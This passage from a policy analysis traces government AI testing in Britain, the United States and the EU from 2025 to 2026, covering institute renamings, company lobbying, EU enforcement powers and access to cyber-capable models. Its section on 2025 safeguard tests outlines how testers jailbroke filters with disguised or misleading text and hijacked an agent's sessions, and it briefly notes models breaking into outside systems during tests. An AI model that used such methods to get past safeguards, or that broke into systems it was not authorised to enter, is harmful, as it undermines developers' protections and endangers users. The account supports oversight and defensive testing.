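Some of the network's members had such access on their own, as the American and British tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 showed. By 2026 the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*.

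Public models suited the network's purpose because every member could run the same files, compare complete logs and publish the results without exposing a company's secrets. But the exercises do not show that developers trust the network with a new model. Developers sign access agreements with individual governments, and the network includes the European Commission, which can fine them under the AI Act. A developer willing to show an unfinished model to British testers therefore has good reason to hesitate before showing it to all ten members.

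### A new name and a narrower purpose

In early December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported the change on 8 December in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* confirmed it the next day and announced that Britain would coordinate the network. The founding statement had referred to understanding AI's risks and suggesting solutions, but members now described their task as measuring and evaluating what advanced AI can do. British ministers presented this as a way to build public trust and encourage adoption.

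The Americans had returned by then, as hosts. NIST said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that its centre takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". It promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions and noted that the emerging consensus reflected much of the centre's own work. The US government evidently still saw the network as useful, mainly for spreading American testing methods.

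That consensus, published in February 2026, had eight points. Members agreed, for example, that testers should set clear objectives, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report how uncertain their results are. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists five unsettled questions, including what testers should share. The Canadian institute, part of the industry ministry ISED, addressed that question in *What information should AI evaluators share?* The institute favoured openness about aims and methods but would withhold material such as datasets on biological weapons and details of successful jailbreaks.

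In July 2026 the members met industry representatives in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the problems from the pilot. It recommends that testers who compare models always grade answers in the same way. They may adapt their prompts to each model to find out what it can do, but they should record every change and its effect.

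The guidance is for third-party evaluators that run existing, automatically graded tests. It doesn't cover agents, attacks on safeguards, a model's tendency to misbehave, studies of whether people do dangerous tasks better with AI, or how to interpret results. Government testers spend much of their time before a release on these areas. Members plan to turn to agents next, and some have already continued work on agents in smaller groups. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) jointly tested whether agents leak data during ordinary use, when nobody is attacking them.

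### One test for several governments

Developers would benefit from a test that several governments accept, since it would spare them the separate national tests that Clegg had objected to. If all ten members tested a model at the same time, the launch would be delayed less than if they tested it in turn, but the company would have to support ten teams at once, and more people would learn its secrets. Governments would also benefit, because small institutes could rely on work they lack the resources to repeat, and large ones could each test for different risks.

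OpenAI has come closest to asking for this. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* proposes a network of national institutions that would establish shared methods and "recognize trusted evidence". In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, the company also says it wants the federal government to lead testing in the United States. Together, these proposals would probably give the American centre's findings the most weight abroad.

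No developer has publicly accepted one institute's result as sufficient for other governments, and no government has offered such an arrangement. OpenAI let both the American and British institutes test GPT-5 before its release in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists cyber, biological and chemical abilities, as well as safeguards, as areas both institutes tested. The overlap was large, but the second test may well have been worth the effort, since two teams attacking the same safeguards can find different weaknesses.

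The network's exercises support that view. Singapore's scoring problem was discovered because two other teams had run the same test. If the other governments had simply accepted the first score, they would have accepted an error. Terminology is a further obstacle. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, records a discussion in which participants noted that standards bodies' vocabularies for risk and evidence only partly overlap, which makes results hard to compare across borders.

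Governments could still accept each other's measurements without accepting each other's conclusions. If an institute shared its code, settings and logs, a partner could check a sample, add tests for its own languages and laws, and decide for itself whether the risk was tolerable. The network's members already do much of this for public models. For unreleased models, they would need the developer's permission to share their findings, and for the most dangerous abilities they would also have to share material they now keep secret.

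## 2025: both institutes drop the word "safety" and testing continues

The order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 had also given the US AI Safety Institute much of its political backing. When NIST announced the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, it presented the planned tests as building on the Biden administration's work. Three days after the repeal, Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It required officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever got in the way of America's "global AI dominance". It also gave the White House 180 days to write an AI Action Plan.

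The new order did not mention the institute or forbid the testing of models. But the institute's future now depended on officials who had been told to look for things to cancel. The administration left the institute out of an AI summit in Paris in February, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". In March, Meyer (2025) wrote in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that mass firings had hit both NIST and the institute hard, but Axios later reported that the institute had narrowly avoided major cuts.

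### Britain changes the name first

On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A few days earlier Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, interpreted the new name as part of an effort to align with Trump.

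Kyle said the new name matched the institute's job. The institute would study how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Kyle promised in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change", but the same announcement narrowed that work by ruling out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Meyer pointed out that the institute had previously looked at whether AI could manipulate public opinion or reinforce social biases, and had invited grant applications on those subjects.

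Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, warned that this could leave no one to address a range of harms. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) partly answered the concern in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, saying that his department would deal with bias through a separate innovation programme and its work on AI assurance. But he did not suggest that either would have access to unreleased models, which was the AI Security Institute's main advantage.

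Meyer also thought, probably wrongly, that the institute had stopped studying whether people could lose control of advanced AI. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle listed threats to human control among the institute's subjects and called losing that control potentially catastrophic. The institute's later tests for sabotage by AI models are further evidence that this research continued.

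Two parts of Kyle's speech mattered more to developers than the new name. He assured them that testing was "not a barrier to market access", and he told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. The government would share the results with its allies but not discuss them in public.

On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services and scientific research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would continue to work closely with the institute. Britain was therefore testing Anthropic's models while considering whether to use them in government, and it hoped to sign similar agreements with other leading developers. A government seeking agreements with AI companies has some reason to avoid embarrassing them, though there is no evidence that this affected a test.

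### What the companies asked the White House for

The American institute still had its old name when the White House asked for advice on the Action Plan. The White House had received 10,068 relevant responses by the 15 March deadline, according to *Comments Received in Response to*, an official page from NITRD, the federal office that helped run the consultation.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published their submissions. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* summarises those of Microsoft and Meta, and Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* describes Meta's in more detail. (Platformer's author disclosed that his partner worked at Anthropic.) The companies differed a good deal on testing:

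| Company | Federal tester | Terms | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, perhaps a redesigned AI Safety Institute | Purely voluntary, with rewards for taking part | Wanted protection from them in return for taking part |
| Anthropic | Yes, the existing institute | Voluntary agreements, with a legal duty on developers to test if the evidence justified it | Did not ask for relief |
| Google | Yes, led by the Commerce Department and NIST | Voluntary, with other governments accepting the results | Wanted federal law to override them, but did not offer testing in exchange |
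| Microsoft | No request in PYMNTS's summary | None given | No request in PYMNTS's summary |
| Meta | No request in either summary | None given | Objected to the cost of differing state rules |

OpenAI (2025) counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year and argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies down. It proposed a single "front door" to the federal government instead, overseen by the Commerce Department. Companies that chose to take part could test their models at secure government sites. They would also receive classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts, and protection for the information they shared. They would be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models, such as those in California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024. OpenAI acknowledged that only Congress could override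 state law. Insurance Journal (2025) summed up the offer as relief from state rules in exchange for voluntary access to models.

The proposal offered companies a large concession for access the government already had. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had agreed to give the institute access to its models without any exemption from state law, and Meyer noted that most leading developers had promised similar cooperation under Biden. Only two developers had signed agreements with the institute, however, and an exemption might have attracted others, since any company that stayed out would still have had to obey state law. But OpenAI did not specify how much access a company had to give, so a developer might have earned the exemption with a few days of shallow testing.

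Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, opened the submission with five pages on freedom, prosperity and competition with China. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* criticised him for not mentioning AI's risks in those pages, although the detailed proposals mentioned cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The newsletter quoted an OpenAI employee who defended the document on the grounds that it was written for its audience.

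Anthropic (2025) asked for more government involvement and did not seek legal protection in return. It wanted the administration to preserve the institute and build on the institute's agreements with companies. It proposed that NIST develop national security tests with the intelligence agencies and other departments, and that the government provide classified computing facilities and hire a team of specialists. Anthropic wrote that if evidence showed that AI systems posed critical national security risks, developers "should be required to test their systems" for those risks.

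That was the only request for compulsory testing among the five, and it was limited. The duty would apply only once the evidence was strong enough, and Anthropic did not set a threshold. Anthropic also did not ask for a law requiring developers to hand their models to the government or wait for its approval. A company that already ran the required tests would have spent less to comply than a rival that didn't.

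Anthropic offered two pieces of evidence for a government testing team. The first was that its latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become worryingly better at helping with parts of biological weapons development. Anthropic said exercises with the American and British institutes had supported this finding. The second was DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download. In Anthropic's tests, R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the person asking was plainly malicious. Anthropic did not think R1 was capable enough to be a serious national security threat, but R1 was still a good argument for government testers because an agreement with American companies could not cover a Chinese model.

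Google was mainly concerned about being tested in too many places. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) suggested that the Commerce Department and NIST create voluntary tests for major risks and help a private testing industry grow. Google also wanted an international norm of "home government" testing, which it called "test once, run everywhere". A developer would work with its own country's government on a narrow set of tests, and other governments would accept the results instead of running their own.

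This was a more direct request for mutual recognition than OpenAI's later proposal for a network of national institutions. For Google, it would have made the American institute the only government tester whose results mattered, even though Google DeepMind is based in London and had been the first leading developer to give the British institute early access. The idea also requires other countries to trust the American institute to judge American products neutrally.

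Google separately asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. It opposed rules that would force companies to disclose trade secrets, and it argued that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse their models. Unlike OpenAI, it did not offer testers access in exchange for these policies.

Testing seems to have been a low priority for the other two companies. PYMNTS's summary of Microsoft's submission covers electricity, data, worker training, and laws against deepfake fraud. This did not mean that Microsoft opposed testing. In 2024 it had told NIST that it was keen to support the agency's work through the institute's consortium, and its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announced agreements with both the American and British institutes.

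Meta devoted most of its submission to defending open-weight models, and warned that export controls on them would let Chinese companies such as DeepSeek take the lead. Meta had less to offer the government than OpenAI did, since officials needed its permission to test a model only before release. Both Meta and Microsoft belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, which did urge the federal government to keep investing in the science of AI security and safety, including better ways to test advanced models (Frontier Model Forum, 2025).

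The companies had also started to avoid the word "safety". According to Platformer, Google used it once in its submission and Meta did not use it, while Anthropic used it only in the institute's name and described the risks in terms of national security.

### The American institute becomes CAISI

The administration considered renaming the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to evidence seen by Axios. A source described a draft announcement that left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name.

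In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He gave no example, and the complaint fits the institute's record badly, since the institute had no power to regulate anyone and companies took part in its tests voluntarily.

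The new list of duties kept most of the old ones:

| Task | AI Safety Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with industry | Main point of contact in government | The same |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers and with evaluators |
| Testing | A broad range of risks, including weak safeguards | Unclassified national security tests, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
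| Advice to developers | Feedback on possible safety improvements | Help with measuring and improving security |
| Standards | Guidance and voluntary standards | The same, plus American "dominance" of international AI standards |
| Foreign AI systems | Outside the 2024 agreements | Comparing them with American ones, tracking their adoption, and looking for back doors and hidden foreign influence |
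| Other agencies | Coordination on testing | The same, with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence bodies named |
| Foreign governments | Joint tests and an international network | Opposing foreign rules that Washington considers excessive for American technology |

FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the institute's main role as "more or less the same". That was broadly true for engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic, since the tests and agreements continued. The phrase "demonstrable risks" could have narrowed the work, because it is hard to demonstrate in advance that a model might deceive its developers or escape their control. But Lutnick's list gave examples and did not exclude other subjects.

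The change in the last row was larger. The old institute had helped other governments test AI, while CAISI also had to help American companies resist those governments' rules. Trade officials in most countries legitimately defend their own industries, but CAISI was given that job while testing the industry's products. If it reported that an American model posed little risk, a European regulator might reasonably wonder whether CAISI's trade role had influenced the finding. Publishing full methods and results would help, but it would still be harder to persuade other governments to accept Google's "test once" idea.

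CAISI's new duties included, in some form, several requests that OpenAI had made in March. OpenAI had asked for a redesigned institute that would act as a single contact for industry, keep testing voluntary, and check foreign models for back doors and malign influence. It had also wanted the government to represent American companies' interests in bodies that set safety and security standards. The overlap doesn't prove that OpenAI shaped the list, since the administration had its own reasons to dislike foreign regulation and many of the tasks already existed.

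OpenAI did not get its exemption from state law. When Lutnick made his announcement, the Senate was considering a tax and spending bill that included a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Senators removed the freeze the following month.

Trade groups welcomed the new centre. CIO Dive quoted Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance (BSA), who looked forward to sharing his members' experience of early work with NIST and to "learning more about the details" of CAISI's plans. His reservation was sensible because the Commerce Department had not immediately answered questions about how the new body differed from the old one. BSA (2025) had asked for compatible rules across countries in its advice on the Action Plan, and CAISI's trade role might help achieve that.

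Courtney Lang of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) was pleased that testing would remain voluntary. She said this would encourage innovation and protect national security, and she urged the administration and Congress to give CAISI and NIST enough resources. ITI had helped organise the October 2024 letter asking Congress to make the old institute permanent, so its position had changed little.

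Funding was a concern because the administration had proposed cutting NIST's budget. Important staff had also left. Transformer reported that in March a coalition including the trade association TechNet and Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned Lutnick against shrinking the agency. Without enough staff, CAISI could keep every duty on its list but test fewer models, or test them less thoroughly.

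The Action Plan, which the White House published in July, settled the immediate question of whether CAISI would survive and gave it the task of working with leading American developers to protect the private sector from AI security risks. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan's support for safety testing and noted that many of its recommendations matched the company's own. Anthropic still wanted the government to set standards for openness about how companies develop AI.

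### The safeguard tests of 2025

Testing continued throughout these changes. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with CAISI and UK AISI. Both companies had given the testers deep access, including versions of their models with reduced safeguards. The testers spent much of their effort attacking the companies' safeguards. This work went on for months and was not tied to a single launch.

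The clearest case was CAISI's testing of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer and visit websites for its user. Early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system worked, and the team then attacked the version that OpenAI released in July. It found two new security flaws that, under certain conditions, would have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent during a session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

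CAISI combined ordinary software flaws with weaknesses in the AI system to build an attack that succeeded about half the time. The testers used ChatGPT Agent to help find the problems. At first they had thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. If they had stopped after that analysis, they would have reported the two flaws as harmless, which is a good argument against limiting such work to a few days before a launch.

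OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving CAISI's report, but customers were already using the product. OpenAI did not disclose how long the flaws had existed before CAISI found them, or whether it had checked for earlier attacks.

UK AISI focused on the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. From May, OpenAI gave the institute's testers prototypes of the safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse, and access to the written reasoning of the AI monitors that detect dangerous conversations. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened its defences, and the testers tried again.

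They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some weaknesses were in the monitors, and others came from how OpenAI had set up the product, which let harmful material pass in or out unchecked. The company responded by changing its software, enforcing its rules better and training its filters further. It did not publish how long these fixes took, so the one-business-day figure applies only to the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent.

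According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings. OpenAI argued that these warnings would probably lead it to ban a real attacker before the attack was ready. That is plausible, but OpenAI had switched off its banning system for the testers, so they saw the warnings but did not test whether it would ban an attacker in time.

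Anthropic let both institutes attack several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that protected Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. The testers found that they could sometimes get past the filters by supplying misleading information or disguising harmful text. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually. After one universal jailbreak revealed a deeper problem, it redesigned its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. The testers also built software that could automatically turn a weak attack into a strong one. Anthropic was still using the results to improve its defences when it published its account.

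Anthropic did not say how many weaknesses there were or how long they took to fix. It said testers had found problems both before and after release, but did not say which ones it had fixed before customers received the models.

Anthropic found that testers with deeper access made more sophisticated discoveries, and that those who worked with a system for months could find complex flaws that a single evaluation might miss. It also wanted to combine government tests with bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI likewise thought that ongoing work could achieve more than one-off tests before a release. It added that protecting AI agents would require new methods from both conventional computer security and AI research.

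The governments wrote much less. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* called in-depth access "necessary" for the work and praised the institute's partnership with CAISI. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*, published on 25 September 2025, stressed protecting American companies and improving measurement and standards. Neither institute discussed any access it had wanted but failed to get.

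### How far this supports voluntary testing

Both companies offered the work as an example for other developers, and there is a good case for following it. Government testers found serious weaknesses, and the companies changed their products as a result. OpenAI's biological safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing in three campaigns, yet UK AISI still produced its dozen or more reports. The cooperation continued after a new American president took office and both institutes changed their names. A law might not have produced the same results. It could force a company to hand over a model, but it would be much harder to make engineers meet testers every week, explain the weak points in their own systems and build special versions for the next attack.

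However, these were the only two developers with signed agreements in the United States at the time. Companies that volunteer for testing may have the strongest safeguards, or at least the most confidence in them. Their experience is not evidence of how a voluntary system would work if a developer refused. Neither company reported delaying a release because of these findings, so it is also unclear how either would have handled a serious flaw that was found a week before launch and took months to fix.

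Good cooperation in 2025 also did not secure access later. Anthropic had always been free to decide whether to give UK AISI early access to its models, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported in September 2026 that the company had not done so for Claude Mythos 5.1.

The companies also controlled most of what the public learned. Both institutes referred readers to the company posts and published no technical report of their own alongside them. In November 2024, the institutes had published their own figures for how often attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded. Ten months later, the two companies' posts gave only one success rate, for the ChatGPT Agent attack, and it was OpenAI that published UK AISI's opinion of OpenAI's safeguards.

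There are good reasons to keep the attacks secret, but the companies could have published the number and severity of the weaknesses, the date they fixed each one, and the results of any repeat tests without helping attackers much. Outsiders cannot tell from the accounts whether OpenAI resolved every report from the British institute or whether Anthropic's redesign worked. The institutes' willingness to recommend the posts is some evidence that they are accurate, because the institutes would probably have objected to a false account. But the institutes also needed the two companies to let them test the next model, which may have made them less willing to object.

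## 2025 and 2026: companies and the European Union's testing rules

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses, so the EU relies less on developers' goodwill.

### What the Act and the Code require

The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger that a very capable model could cause large-scale harm. A model usually qualifies because of the amount of computing used to train it, but the Commission can also designate one because of its abilities.

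The law, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires developers of these models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including attacks meant to expose weaknesses. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the models and their hardware from attackers. The article does not require anyone outside the company to do the testing.

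The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, explains in much more detail how a company can meet these duties. Independent experts wrote it, and signing is voluntary. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. According to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, signatories must complete a full risk assessment two weeks before they put a model on the European market. They can go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable.

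The chapter also asks signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators before a release. They can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. These exceptions are fairly generous in a field with few qualified evaluators. The evaluator can be a private firm, so the Code does not guarantee that any government can examine a model before launch.

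A company that refuses to sign the Code still has to obey the Act, and must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. The Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to send other companies more requests for information (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). It must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine.

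### Who signed, and why Meta did not

The Commission named the first signatories of its code of practice on 1 August 2025. Kroet (2025) counted 26, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. By September 2026, the official list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had shrunk to 21 companies. It still included those five, along with Anthropic and Mistral. The Commission lists xAI separately because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed.

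Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. He said it created legal uncertainty, contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", and would hold back the development and release of frontier models in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI said it supported AI safety but called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and singled out the copyright rules as overreach.

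Google signed the Code but made a milder version of Meta's complaint. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, worried that the Code could slow approvals, expose trade secrets and depart from existing copyright law. Anthropic was more positive and said the Code promoted the transparency, safety and accountability it already supported.

The companies were arguing about more than testing. xAI accepted the testing chapter and rejected the other two, and Kaplan did not say which chapter led Meta to refuse. Meta's refusal is therefore weak evidence that a leading developer found the testing rules unacceptable.

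### The powers that began in August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that the EU published on 24 July 2026, left those dates unchanged but postponed the main rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those embedded in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the law also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

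The Commission's main powers over model developers are these:

| Power | When the Commission can use it | What it can require |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | To check whether a developer is complying | Documents about the model, its training and its tests |
| Model evaluation | When the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk | Access for officials or independent experts |
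| Corrective measures | After finding a breach or a serious systemic risk | Steps to reduce the risk; in extreme cases, withdrawal or recall |
| Interim order | In urgent cases, on preliminary evidence of a breach | Steps that can include keeping a model off the market |
| Fine | After giving the developer a chance to respond | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

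A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3%, the same limit as for the other offences, under the amended law in the European Commission's *Article 101*. Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% for refusing access.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, lets the European Commission ask for access to a model's files, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on. Testers can ask to inspect and change the system's state while they use it, and to have every level of access that the company's employees have. This is close to what Apollo Research wanted for outside testers. The Commission can also make a developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, a protection Britain had to negotiate for in 2023.

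Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before the Commission requests access. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in the past 12 months. This rule is sensible, but some of the most experienced private evaluators earn their living from such contracts.

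### Before a release, the law is less clear

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". A developer could therefore argue that the Commission has no right to evaluate a model before it goes on sale in Europe, and never has the right to evaluate one that the company uses only internally.

Other parts of the law suggest that the Commission can act before a model reaches the market. Developers must address risks that arise during development, and they must tell the Commission once they realise that a model they are building will count among the most advanced. An interim order can also stop a model from reaching the market, which would make little sense if the Commission could act only afterwards. The courts will probably have to decide how to reconcile these provisions.

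CMS raised the same problem in April 2026 over Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners. CMS thought the model clearly posed a systemic risk, but was unsure whether the Act covered a model that was blocked in Europe and then used to attack European systems. Anthropic could probably have relied on the exclusion for research and testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts raised wider doubts in September, after several companies disclosed that models had broken into outside systems during tests.

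### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office prefers to begin with technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss a developer's practices with the company. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as the office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers kept for cases where talking is not enough.

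The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. Many questions concerned copyright, but developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers gave outside evaluators and what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She did not name the companies. Some developers of advanced models received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

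In October, Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the office had started to enforce the rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests. The office had found the documents that the companies volunteered after the summer's incidents insufficient, and the law let it insist on answers. The requests cover the same topics as those made in August, so they may be the same ones.

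The Commission has also made threats. In September its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control and pointed out that the Commission could order a recall, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). But the Commission has not announced any fines or compulsory model evaluations.

Staffing may be one reason, since a right to inspect source code is of limited use without enough people who can understand it. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists. Christoph cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030.

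### How ENISA got Mythos 5

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing frontier models in 2026, which it obtained through negotiation. The hardest to obtain was Mythos, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic announced it in April and shared it with a group of companies and organisations called Project Glasswing, which at first included no EU institution. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access because Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments depended on.

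In May, 30 members of the European Parliament asked Virkkunen to help ENISA get access. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Regnier warned that once the AI Office's powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos.

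Anthropic agreed around the end of May to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported. They then had to work out how ENISA would keep the model secure. A temporary American export order also cut the agency off in June. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, three months after selected partners had received it.

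By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners, but ENISA did not have it. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* pointed out that neither Anthropic nor the Commission disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 the agency was testing. ENISA might have had a version with most safeguards removed or one that refused many of its requests, and the results would need to be interpreted differently in each case.

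OpenAI moved faster. According to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026), ENISA had already received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber model, and it got GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September.

The threat of a formal demand may well have helped ENISA get the model. Anthropic made its offer after Regnier's warning, and ENISA received the model weeks after the Commission's powers began, but the export order and the security talks make this timing hard to interpret. The power to demand a model also belongs to the Commission, not to ENISA. The Commission has not said whether the pressure worked, and Regnier attributed the result to "constructive collaboration".

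### Does a legal duty bring better access?

The Commission's legal right has not brought earlier access so far. The British institute, which has no legal power, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, while ENISA received it afterwards. Britain had also tested Mythos Preview by April. Britain's years of joint work with developers and its larger technical team probably matter more to them than a right that the Commission has yet to use.

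On paper, the EU has a stronger claim to deep access than Britain or the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to give British and American testers versions of their models with reduced safeguards in 2025, but no developer has publicly offered a government everything on the Commission's list. However, companies that share weak points with testers they work with voluntarily may become more guarded when the same information could lead to a fine. The EU could then receive complete documents but less of the candid, week-by-week help that made the 2025 tests productive.

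The companies' main objection, that the rules slow releases in Europe, has some merit. A two-week gap between the assessment and the launch is a disadvantage when rivals release new models every few weeks, and a company can avoid it by launching elsewhere first. European customers would then wait for a product that people in other countries, including attackers, could already use. But Google and Meta did not say how long a delay they expected, and two weeks is short compared with the three months that ENISA waited under a voluntary arrangement. Testing a model before its release is also meant to delay it somewhat.

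Supporters of a legal duty reply that a company can withdraw voluntary access at any time, as Anthropic did in September when it released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said an institute in this position "has no teeth", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This is the best argument for the European approach. A developer that dislikes the Commission's questions cannot simply stop answering them, and the duty covers companies that would never have volunteered.

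The argument would be stronger if the Commission had used its power to get Mythos 5.1. And if the American government forbids a company to export a model, the Commission can keep that model off the European market, but no European law can give the Commission's testers access to it.

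## April and May 2026: Claude Mythos Preview and the extension of US agreements to five developers

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that prompted a rush for access in Europe. In a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of security flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem.

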